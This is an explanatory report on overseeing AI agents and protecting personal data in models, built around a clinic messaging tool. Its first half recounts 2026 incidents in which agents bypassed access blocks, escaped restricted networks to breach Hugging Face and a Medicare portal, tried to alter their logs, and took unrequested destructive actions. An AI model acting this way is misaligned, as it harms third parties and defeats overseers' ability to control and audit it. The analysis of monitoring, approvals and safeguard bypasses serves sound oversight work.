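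An indirect route is harder to spot. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet connection, but they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal service they could use to get software packages. So permissions limit harm only while the barriers enforcing them work, and a more capable model is more likely to get through those barriers. The clinic's managers should at least list what each program connected to the tool can itself reach.

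### Why people approve almost everything

Coding agents have usually asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier company figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9%.

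Anthropic paid for a coding study with 1,053 professional testers to find out what people miss. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, and they might have taken more care with their own code. Anthropic also published the study to promote an automated alternative. Even so, the true rate could be much higher than 5% and the prompts would still not look like a reliable safeguard against obvious dangers.

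People who get constant prompts learn to approve them because approval almost always turns out fine. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day, and one in a thousand is dangerous. She sees a dangerous one every ten working days. If she catches 13.6% of them, she makes one catch about every 15 weeks, after more than 7,000 other prompts. Refusing also interrupts her work immediately, since the agent stops and she has to work out what it should do instead. Dangerous requests appear in the same box as harmless ones, with the same button.

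According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. A control that irritates people enough that they turn it off can therefore protect them less than a milder one.

Users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. A plan comes before any work, so rejecting it wastes little effort, and it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. However, users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch more dangers. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, though some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that it does.

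Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a classifier check each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, partly because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

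### Approval only at critical points

An organisation with limited attention for oversight can reserve it for the steps that matter. Singapore took this approach in a framework for AI agents launched on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework is guidance for organisations that use agents, whether built or bought. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026) reports that it combines limits on an agent's autonomy and access with approval checkpoints for human oversight. According to Fintech News Singapore, the agency that developed the framework also warns of automation bias, where people place too much trust in systems that have worked well before.

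Placing checkpoints only at critical steps gives the reviewer fewer requests and more time for each, and makes a refusal less likely to seem like an interruption. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps are critical. In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. A designer who considered only payments critical would not have put a checkpoint before either action.

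Singapore's approach therefore works best with narrow permissions. If the assistant had been able to change only its own user's bookings, nobody would have needed to foresee that it might remove someone else. There is little evidence yet on how many more dangerous steps people catch when checkpoints are occasional than when prompts are constant. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests they would catch more at occasional checkpoints, but even 17% is low.

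### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

A record of an agent's actions helps only if it is complete and the agent can't change it. OpenAI found that models involved in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and automated graders read.

Three sets of incidents in 2026 show that a good record doesn't guarantee early discovery:

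| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When it told those affected | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 days |
| Claude models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Roughly three to four months for the earliest |

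Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts its security signals, and that the combination of several signals revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the logs because they contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. The attackers had obtained credentials and some internal data. According to security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test they were trying to solve.

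Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI began investigating its agents only on 19 July, after an alert about other activity in its research network. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. The companies linked the attack to the agents by comparing records. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and an account the agents had used appeared in both companies' investigations.

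In the Medicare case, an agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal OpenAI test. When a government statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review its models' past activity.

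According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Australian inquiry will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the hack. An alert for agents that persist after a refusal might have allowed OpenAI to detect it the day it happened.

OpenAI then took 30 days to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for vulnerability reports, and that Services Australia, which runs the portal, passed the message to ASD five days later. This stage lacked a deadline for notification and a contact who would recognise the message as urgent.

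Anthropic began reviewing its own test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, none of which had noticed. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July, although the earliest transcripts dated back to April.

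Claude's test instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic says checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A reviewer checking transcripts at random would have had to sample about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. When serious events are this rare, software has to search the whole record for specific signs, such as a connection to an outside address, and people can then read the few runs it finds.

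### An alert without a rule for stopping

OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchange unauthorised messages and gain disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had taken administrator control of the internal package service on 26 June, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use broke the service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

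On this account, the missing control was a rule about when to stop. A cybersecurity test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so responders could easily explain the alert away. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. Independent evidence on this point is limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision of 27 June.

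OpenAI has since changed what happens after a severe alert. In June, responders needed a reason to stop a test. Now the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its monitors check models' chains of thought and actions, and page staff at any hour. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face, but it already knew what to look for when it made this estimate.

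Such a rule works badly if most alerts are false. Suppose a tool takes 400 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the alert catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will raise about eight false alerts a day, and only about one alert in ten will be real. Pausing the tool at every alert would make it much less useful, and staff would learn to dismiss alerts by habit, much as developers learn to approve prompts. It is better to pause automatically only for a few kinds of action that should never happen, and to send other alerts to a person for review.

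### Stopping and undoing

Stopping a system can take days. On 20 July OpenAI's responders ended the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The company did not finish shutting down all known work with that family of models until 23 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. An organisation that ends only the visible process may leave behind accounts, stored keys or scheduled jobs that still work.

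Whether an action can be reversed depends on what it affected. Hugging Face could rebuild its compromised machines and replace its credentials, but it could not take back data that someone had already read. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package. The public registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

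Since reversal is so uncertain, the time before a stop matters a great deal. If r is the largest number of actions a system may take per hour, and t is the number of hours between its first wrong action and the stop, then

wrong actions before the stop ≤ r · t

An alert reduces the time t, and a rate limit reduces the rate r. In the 2026 incidents, t was days or months, so any protection during that time had to come from limits on what the agents could do and from the defences of the systems they reached.

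### A clinic tool that sends and books

With the tool that only drafts, the clinic needs fairly little of this. The tool reads extracts and writes text, and the nurse's decision to send is the approval. She misses many harmful drafts, but the tool can't act while she is away. The record should contain the draft, the version she sent and the extracts the model received, so that the managers can later find out whether the medication list was missing. (How long they may keep patients' messages is a privacy question.)

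Suppose the managers also want the tool to send messages and book appointments. Each of the 100 daily messages might take four actions: opening the record, checking the calendar, making a booking and sending a reply. If the nurse had to approve every action, she would answer 400 prompts a day. In the 200 minutes she now spends on drafts, she would have 30 seconds for each prompt.

If 60 of the 100 messages involve medical advice and the checkpoint requires her approval only for those replies, she has three minutes and twenty seconds for each. She needs three and a half minutes to compare a draft with the full record, so she could do nearly all of the medical checks properly, provided the software sorts messages correctly. It might missort a message that asks to move an appointment and mentions chest pain in the last line, so the rule should send doubtful messages to the nurse.

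For the other 40 messages, the managers can rely on narrow permissions. The tool could be allowed to offer open appointments but not to cancel or move another patient's booking, which would prevent a repeat of the gym case. It could confirm bookings with a fixed template, filling in only the date and time, so that it couldn't add medical advice. Its account should have no access to prescriptions or test orders.

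The clinic would also need an alert and someone on duty to respond to it. Suppose the tool is limited to 20 bookings an hour, and an update makes it misread dates. If the receptionist notices at the end of an eight-hour day, up to 160 bookings could be wrong. If the alert and her response together take half an hour, at most 10 could be wrong. She must be able to suspend the tool without asking a manager. The clinic must also still be able to take bookings by telephone, or she will hesitate to suspend it.

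The managers can correct most wrong bookings if the record shows the calendar before each change. But a patient who comes on the wrong day has lost a morning, and someone else may have taken her original slot. A wrong reply about ibuprofen is much harder to undo, because the patient may take the tablets before anyone calls her. The clinic could therefore reasonably let the tool book appointments by itself while a nurse still approves every reply that contains medical advice.

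## Personal data inside the model

Narrow permissions stop the clinic's tool from reading records it isn't connected to, but they can't remove information already in the model's parameters. Suppose a patient once mentioned her blood thinner and her phone number on a health forum. If the provider trained the model on that page, the model might be able to repeat both to a stranger.

Under European law, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including information that is already public. A name on a public staff page counts, and so does a forum post under a nickname if somebody could work out who wrote it.

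### How personal data get in

Much of the personal data in a model comes from web scraping, in which a program follows links and copies whatever it finds. This includes information that people posted about themselves and information that others posted about them. Licensed data can also contain personal information. A forum's owner may sell a provider access to years of posts under terms that members accepted long before anyone trained chatbots on such posts.

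Users' conversations are another source of personal data, because people type in their own details and other people's. Chiara (2025) reports that OpenAI let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, so some people's conversations are used unless they opt out. The clinic should therefore check that its contract forbids the provider from training on patients' messages.

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial training set, so the best counts of personal data come from public ones. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from web pages saved between 2014 and 2022. The audit found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. The curators had used face-detection software to blur faces, but the audit estimated that the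 software missed at least 100 million faces.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate that the Pile, a public text training set of 383 billion tokens, contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses, and 280,000 phone numbers in the ordinary North American format. They searched the whole set with pattern-matching software, checked a sample of the matches by hand, and scaled the totals by the share that were genuine.

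The auditors could find the passports because the dataset was public, and anyone else could find them too. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times. The curators published links instead of images, so later users can't download an image once its host deletes it, but earlier users keep their copies. The curators also published the position of every face that the software had detected so that users could blur it, but Hong and colleagues point out that the same positions let anyone extract the faces.

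Something similar happened with LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset. Its makers offered a search tool so that people could find pictures of themselves, but the tool also let strangers look for those pictures. When one person found their own medical records and asked to have them removed, one of the makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Scattered information is hard to find even when nobody has hidden it. Legal scholars call this protection "practical obscurity", and people lose it when the information is gathered into a searchable collection.

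These cases strengthen the argument for confidential access, but if secrecy keeps the same people from learning that a provider has their records, they can't object to the use of those records.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model can store some passages from its training data in its parameters well enough to reproduce them, even though it doesn't keep a copy of the files. Researchers call this memorisation. It is more common in larger models and for passages that appear more often in the data.

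In the standard test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it continues with exactly the next 50. A success is unlikely to be luck. Even with a 50% chance of guessing each token, a model would get all 50 right only about once in a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) attempts. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorized the passage.

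*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with four commercial models from 2025 and 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They then measured the share of the book that came back in long, nearly verbatim passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. They did have to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, after which Claude produced 95.8% of the novel and GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

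The procedure failed on a control book that came out after the models were trained, which supports the view that the text recovered from other books came from the training data. But most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mostly picked books that an open-weight model was known to have memorised.

The experiment used books rather than private records. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, whereas a patient's forum post may appear once. The experiment shows that a closed model can reproduce long passages from its training data for an ordinary customer, but not that it would reproduce the patient's post.

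The best evidence on personal data comes from older and smaller open models, because researchers need the training data to check the results. Subramani and colleagues confirmed by hand that 483 contact details appeared in the Pile, then gave models up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on the Pile, completed 13.6% of them exactly, including about 20% of the email addresses, 14% of the IP addresses and 3% of the phone numbers. The smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7%.

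*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers gave GPT-J-6B, an open model, only a blank email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers had to check every address against that data, because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one.

Much of what looks like memorisation may be guesswork, however. If a page names Maria Rossi and her university, a model can often guess her email address without ever having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away:

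cue = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

Researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest completed about 1% of email addresses exactly. The prompts for those addresses already contained, on average, a string matching 90% of the address, compared with 50% for the addresses it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts that revealed little about the answer, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

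Their objection applies to some of the Pythia results, since Subramani and colleagues did not control for such cues. It doesn't explain the GPT-J result, because a blank header contains no name to guess from. But the Enron emails repeat the same addresses many times, which makes those addresses easier to memorise. These studies suggest that a model is unlikely to reproduce a phone number that appeared once in a forum post, and somewhat likely to reproduce contact details that appeared often.

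A model that correctly guesses a person's address can harm them as much as one that memorised it, because a stranger gets the address either way. But the two cases need different remedies, since deleting the address from the training data would not stop a model from guessing it.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

The patient may only want to know whether the provider trained the model on her post. Testers can look for evidence of this without access to the training data, using a method called membership inference. They measure the probability the model assigns to the text, usually compare it with the probability of similar texts or with another model's score, and treat an unusually high value as a sign that the model was trained on the text. They need the probability of each token, which many providers of closed models don't reveal.

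Researchers judge a test of whether a text was in the training data by the chance that it scores a random text from that data higher than a random text from outside it. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, and the results were close to 0.5 across languages. Most passages appear only once or a few times in a large model's training data, so each has little effect on the model, and ordinary sentences are easy to predict even if the model was not trained on them.

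One person would learn very little even from a somewhat better test. Suppose the test flags 20% of the posts a provider trained on and 10% of the posts it didn't. If the provider trained on 10 of 100 similar posts, the test would flag 2 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. If a patient's post were flagged, the chance that the provider had trained on it would be 2 in 11, or about 18%.

Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that nobody outside the company can measure the rate of false alarms, because doing so would require an otherwise identical model that had not trained on the post. They recommend planting evidence in advance. A forum could invent 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random, and later test whether the model assigns a higher probability to that string than to the 999 others. A model that had never seen the string would rank it highest only once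 in 1,000 times. This could show that a provider scraped the forum, but it doesn't help with a post that is already ten years old.

### Whether a model contains personal data in law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data. If a model's parameters count as personal data, a provider processes personal data whenever it stores or distributes the model, and so does a clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computer. If they don't, patients have rights only over the training files, the prompts and the outputs.

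Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was requested by Ireland's authority. It holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all the means that the provider or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

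Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, none of which refers to a particular person, so storing the model is not processing personal data. On this view, people can assert their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. The authority accepted that models sometimes reproduce training data, but did not think this showed that the parameters contain personal data.

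How a model stores data seems a weak basis for the Hamburg view. A compressed file also contains no readable names, but nobody would call a compressed patient list anonymous if ordinary software could open it. A better argument for the Hamburg view is that nobody can extract anything about the great majority of people in the training data, so it would be odd to treat the whole model as data about each of them. The Board's test can account for this because it depends on how easily data can be extracted. But it is hard for a provider to be confident of passing, because failed extraction attempts, however many, don't rule out a prompt that would succeed.

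Copyright law offers a parallel. Ahmed and colleagues note that a German court, in a ruling under appeal, found that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters can be infringing copies. The ruling supports the idea that a model can contain information in a legal sense, although copyright and data protection law apply different tests to that information.

### The legal basis for training and people's rights

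The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data. A company that scrapes billions of pages can't ask everyone for consent, so providers usually rely on legitimate interest. According to the Board's opinion, the provider must have a lawful and specific interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and people's own interests must not outweigh it. The last condition depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect the use. Someone who posted on an open forum in 2012 could expect strangers to read the post, but it is less clear that she could have expected a company to train a language model on it.

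The Board neither approved scraping in general nor ruled it out. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for the training, though only in interim proceedings.

Health data have stronger protection under the GDPR. A company may not process them unless an exception applies. One exception is for data that the person has manifestly made public herself. This might cover the patient's own post about her blood thinner, but not her daughter's post about it, and a scraper can't easily tell the two apart. American law is often looser. Hong and colleagues explain that California's main privacy law doesn't cover much of what people have made public, whereas the GDPR has no general exemption for public information.

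In the Board's opinion, an organisation that uses somebody else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the provider unlawfully processed personal data to develop it. The clinic could ask where the data came from and check whether an authority or court has found a violation, but it can't do much more with a closed model.

People can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected, object to processing, and in some cases demand erasure. A provider can search its training files for a person's name or email address, although it may miss posts under a nickname. The model's parameters contain no entry for that person that anyone could print out, correct or delete. Chiara describes a form on OpenAI's website that lets people object to the use of their data for training. An objection can keep a post out of the next model's training data, but it doesn't remove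 what the current model has already learned from the post.

Some of the false statements a model makes about people do not appear in its training data. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons. The story was false, though it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but OpenAI had no false record to correct.

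### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to raise these questions with a large provider. It temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach, and conditionally suspended the ban in April. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the first fine under the GDPR over generative AI. Most relevant here, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy notices, its lack of age checks and its failure to report the breach, and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

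On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. Tribunale di Roma (2026) deals only with the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that Italy had no authority to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one. The court held that because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should then have passed the case to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before that date, but the judge found no legal basis for treating them differently.

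The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a paper by legal scholars, doubts that it can. It argues that Ireland's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish establishment, which didn't exist in the relevant sense when the conduct took place. If this is right, no authority could punish what OpenAI did at the launch, and other companies could escape pending fines by opening an EU office. The paper's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer without an EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately.

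The Garante has removed its decision from its website. The notice in its place, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), describes the removal as temporary and cites the judgment.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Lawmakers could settle some of these questions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a companion to the AI Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the change would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions. Data with the names removed would also no longer count as personal data for a company that had no means of re-identifying the people. A provider that bought such records from a hospital could argue that the GDPR didn't apply to its use of them.

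The member states' governments have resisted the changes. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that a first compromise text had dropped several of them but left the AI provisions unresolved. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that a text of 21 May had deleted both the new definition of personal data and the legitimate-interest provision for AI. The proposal was then still before the Council, and the Parliament would also have to agree to any compromise before it became law. If the deletion stands, providers can still rely on legitimate interest but must justify it case by case, as they do now.

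### Filtering and output blocking

A provider can remove personal data before training. For trillions of words, this usually means pattern-matching, because tools that use a model to recognise personal data are only slightly better and far too slow, as Subramani and colleagues explain. Patterns work fairly well for email addresses: about 77% of the matches in the Pile were genuine. For phone numbers in the ordinary format, only 22% were genuine, since many other numbers have ten digits. A filter that deleted every match would remove a lot of harmless text. It would also miss a sentence such as "the only dentist in our village has HIV", which identifies someone without containing a pattern to match.

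Removing one person's data may expose someone else's. Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that a model retrained without some people's details could start to reproduce other people's details that had previously been safe from extraction. A provider that honours an erasure request therefore has to test the retrained model.

An outsider can check filtering thoroughly only with access to the filtered data, because extraction tests can only prove that a filter missed something.

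Output blocking is meant to keep personal data out of the model's answers without removing it from the training data or the parameters. The provider may train the model to refuse requests for private details, or have separate software check each answer against a list. This is quick to set up and often the only thing a provider can do about a false statement like the one about Holmen. But filters that look for exact matches are easy to get around. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every verbatim copy of training text, and the model still reproduced the text with small changes. Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board.

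Blocking is the easiest remedy to test from outside, because an auditor can ask the product for the data and see whether it refuses. But a refusal does not show that the data is gone from the underlying model. Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, so the text was still in the parameters despite the refusals.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The provider can do this exactly by deleting the data and training again from scratch, but for a leading model that is far too expensive to do whenever someone asks. A common approximation is to train the model a little further with the goal reversed, so that the unwanted text becomes less probable, while also training it normally on other text to preserve its remaining abilities.

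These methods do not yet work reliably enough to count as erasure. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models after unlearning of this kind and found that they retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. When they then stored the parameters with fewer digits, as is routine to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because the rounding had mostly removed the small adjustments that suppressed the text. Abilities that safety training has suppressed can return in a similar way.

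A regulator would have trouble confirming that a provider had unlearned the patient's post. Extraction would probably have failed even before the unlearning, and membership inference is too weak to show a difference for one record. With white-box access, the regulator could at least try rounding or further training. Otherwise the best evidence would be the provider's own records of which data it removed and when it retrained.

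### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can depend on any one record. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve chance. Let M be the procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

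The smaller ε is, the less difference one record can make. δ is a small amount by which the chance can exceed the limit. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without the patient's post had a one-in-a-million chance of producing her phone number in response to some prompt, a model trained with the post would have a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

The same inequality limits membership inference. Leaving δ aside, a tester who starts with even odds that the post was in the data can end up at most e² / (1 + e²), or about 88%, sure that it was, however good the test. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, but it covers the worst case, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

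To train in this way, a developer calculates for each record how it would change the parameters, shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed size C, and adds random noise to the total:

update = (1/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise)

Here gᵢ is the parameter change computed from record i, B is the number of records in the batch, and the noise is proportional to C. No single record can then change the parameters enough to stand out from the noise. The noise also obscures some of what the developer wants the model to learn. The usual remedy is to use much larger batches, which requires more computing power.

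Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with one billion parameters, was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google ran the standard 50-token test and detected no memorisation. The privacy training reduced the model's accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored about 11%, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size. Google judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. It is too inaccurate to be used for medical questions, such as those about blood thinners.

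The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. If the patient's phone number appears in five sequences, the factor rises from e² to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the one-in-a-million chance could rise to about 2%. The guarantee gives practically no protection to someone whose details appear on hundreds of pages.

An outsider can't determine ε, the privacy bound in differential privacy, from a finished model alone. Researchers can plant unusual records before training and test whether the model reveals them. This may prove that a claimed ε is too low, but it can't prove that the claim is right. To confirm it, an auditor would have to check the training code, the noise added during training and how the developer divided the data into records. This is still easier than searching the data for everyone who might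 appear in them.

A provider can also apply differential privacy only to the most sensitive stage of training. If the clinic let the provider fine-tune a model on past messages, the provider could add noise only during fine-tuning. This reduces accuracy much less than adding noise throughout training, because the model has already learned to write from other text. It would limit what the model could reveal from patients' messages to the clinic, but not from anything they had posted on the web.

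## Overseeing use without reading everyone's conversations

Patients' messages are useful to an overseer even if nobody trains a model on them. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and no auditor can foresee everything a patient will ask, so the main evidence about a closed model is how it behaves in real use. But that evidence consists of people's messages, their attached files and the model's replies, and much of it is as private as a medical record.

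Outsiders see very little of how people use generative AI models. Wan and colleagues found that use after release is among the subjects companies disclose the least about.

### The copies of one message

When the patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen, her question soon exists in several places:

| Copy | Who holds it | For how long | Who may read it | Could it train a later model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
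| Message and reply in the medical record | The clinic | Usually years, under the rules for medical records | Staff involved in her care | Only if the clinic releases it |
| Tool's log, with the draft and the extracts | The clinic | As long as the managers decide | Managers investigating an error | Only if the clinic releases it |
| Request on the provider's servers | The provider | From no time at all to months, depending on the contract | Automated monitors, and sometimes staff | Only if the contract allows it |
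| Copy that a safety monitor has flagged | The provider | Possibly years | Safety staff | Depends on the provider's terms |

The patient wrote to the clinic to get an answer, and she may not know that the provider exists. Under the GDPR, the clinic would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to use her data, and the provider would be a processor, which may use the data only on the clinic's instructions. A provider that trained its own models on her message would go beyond that role and need its own legal basis.

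The contract protects her only while staff use the tool it covers. If the nurse pasted the message into a personal chatbot account, the provider's consumer terms would apply. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all of them trained on users' chats by default.

### What providers keep

Consumer terms vary widely and change often. In late 2025, Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days if not, while OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. OpenAI kept requests and replies from businesses that connected their own software to its models for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and trained on them only if the customer agreed.

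Google's Gemini app keeps an adult's activity for 18 months by default, according to Notebookcheck, and users can choose 3 or 36 months or switch off automatic deletion. Human reviewers also read some of the chats. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes a notice in the app telling users not to enter anything they wouldn't want reviewed. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the reviewers' copy, which Google (2025) says it stores apart from the user's account for up to three years.

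In November 2026, Google announced two changes in *We're updating controls in the Gemini app*. Users can now keep their chat history without letting Google train on it, whereas before they had to give up the history. But if they switch history off, Google will keep future chats for around two months. The previous limit was 72 hours, according to UA.News' *Google introduces separate chat history and AI training settings*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. UA.News adds that users have to find the training opt-out themselves, and that opting out doesn't remove chats already in the training data.

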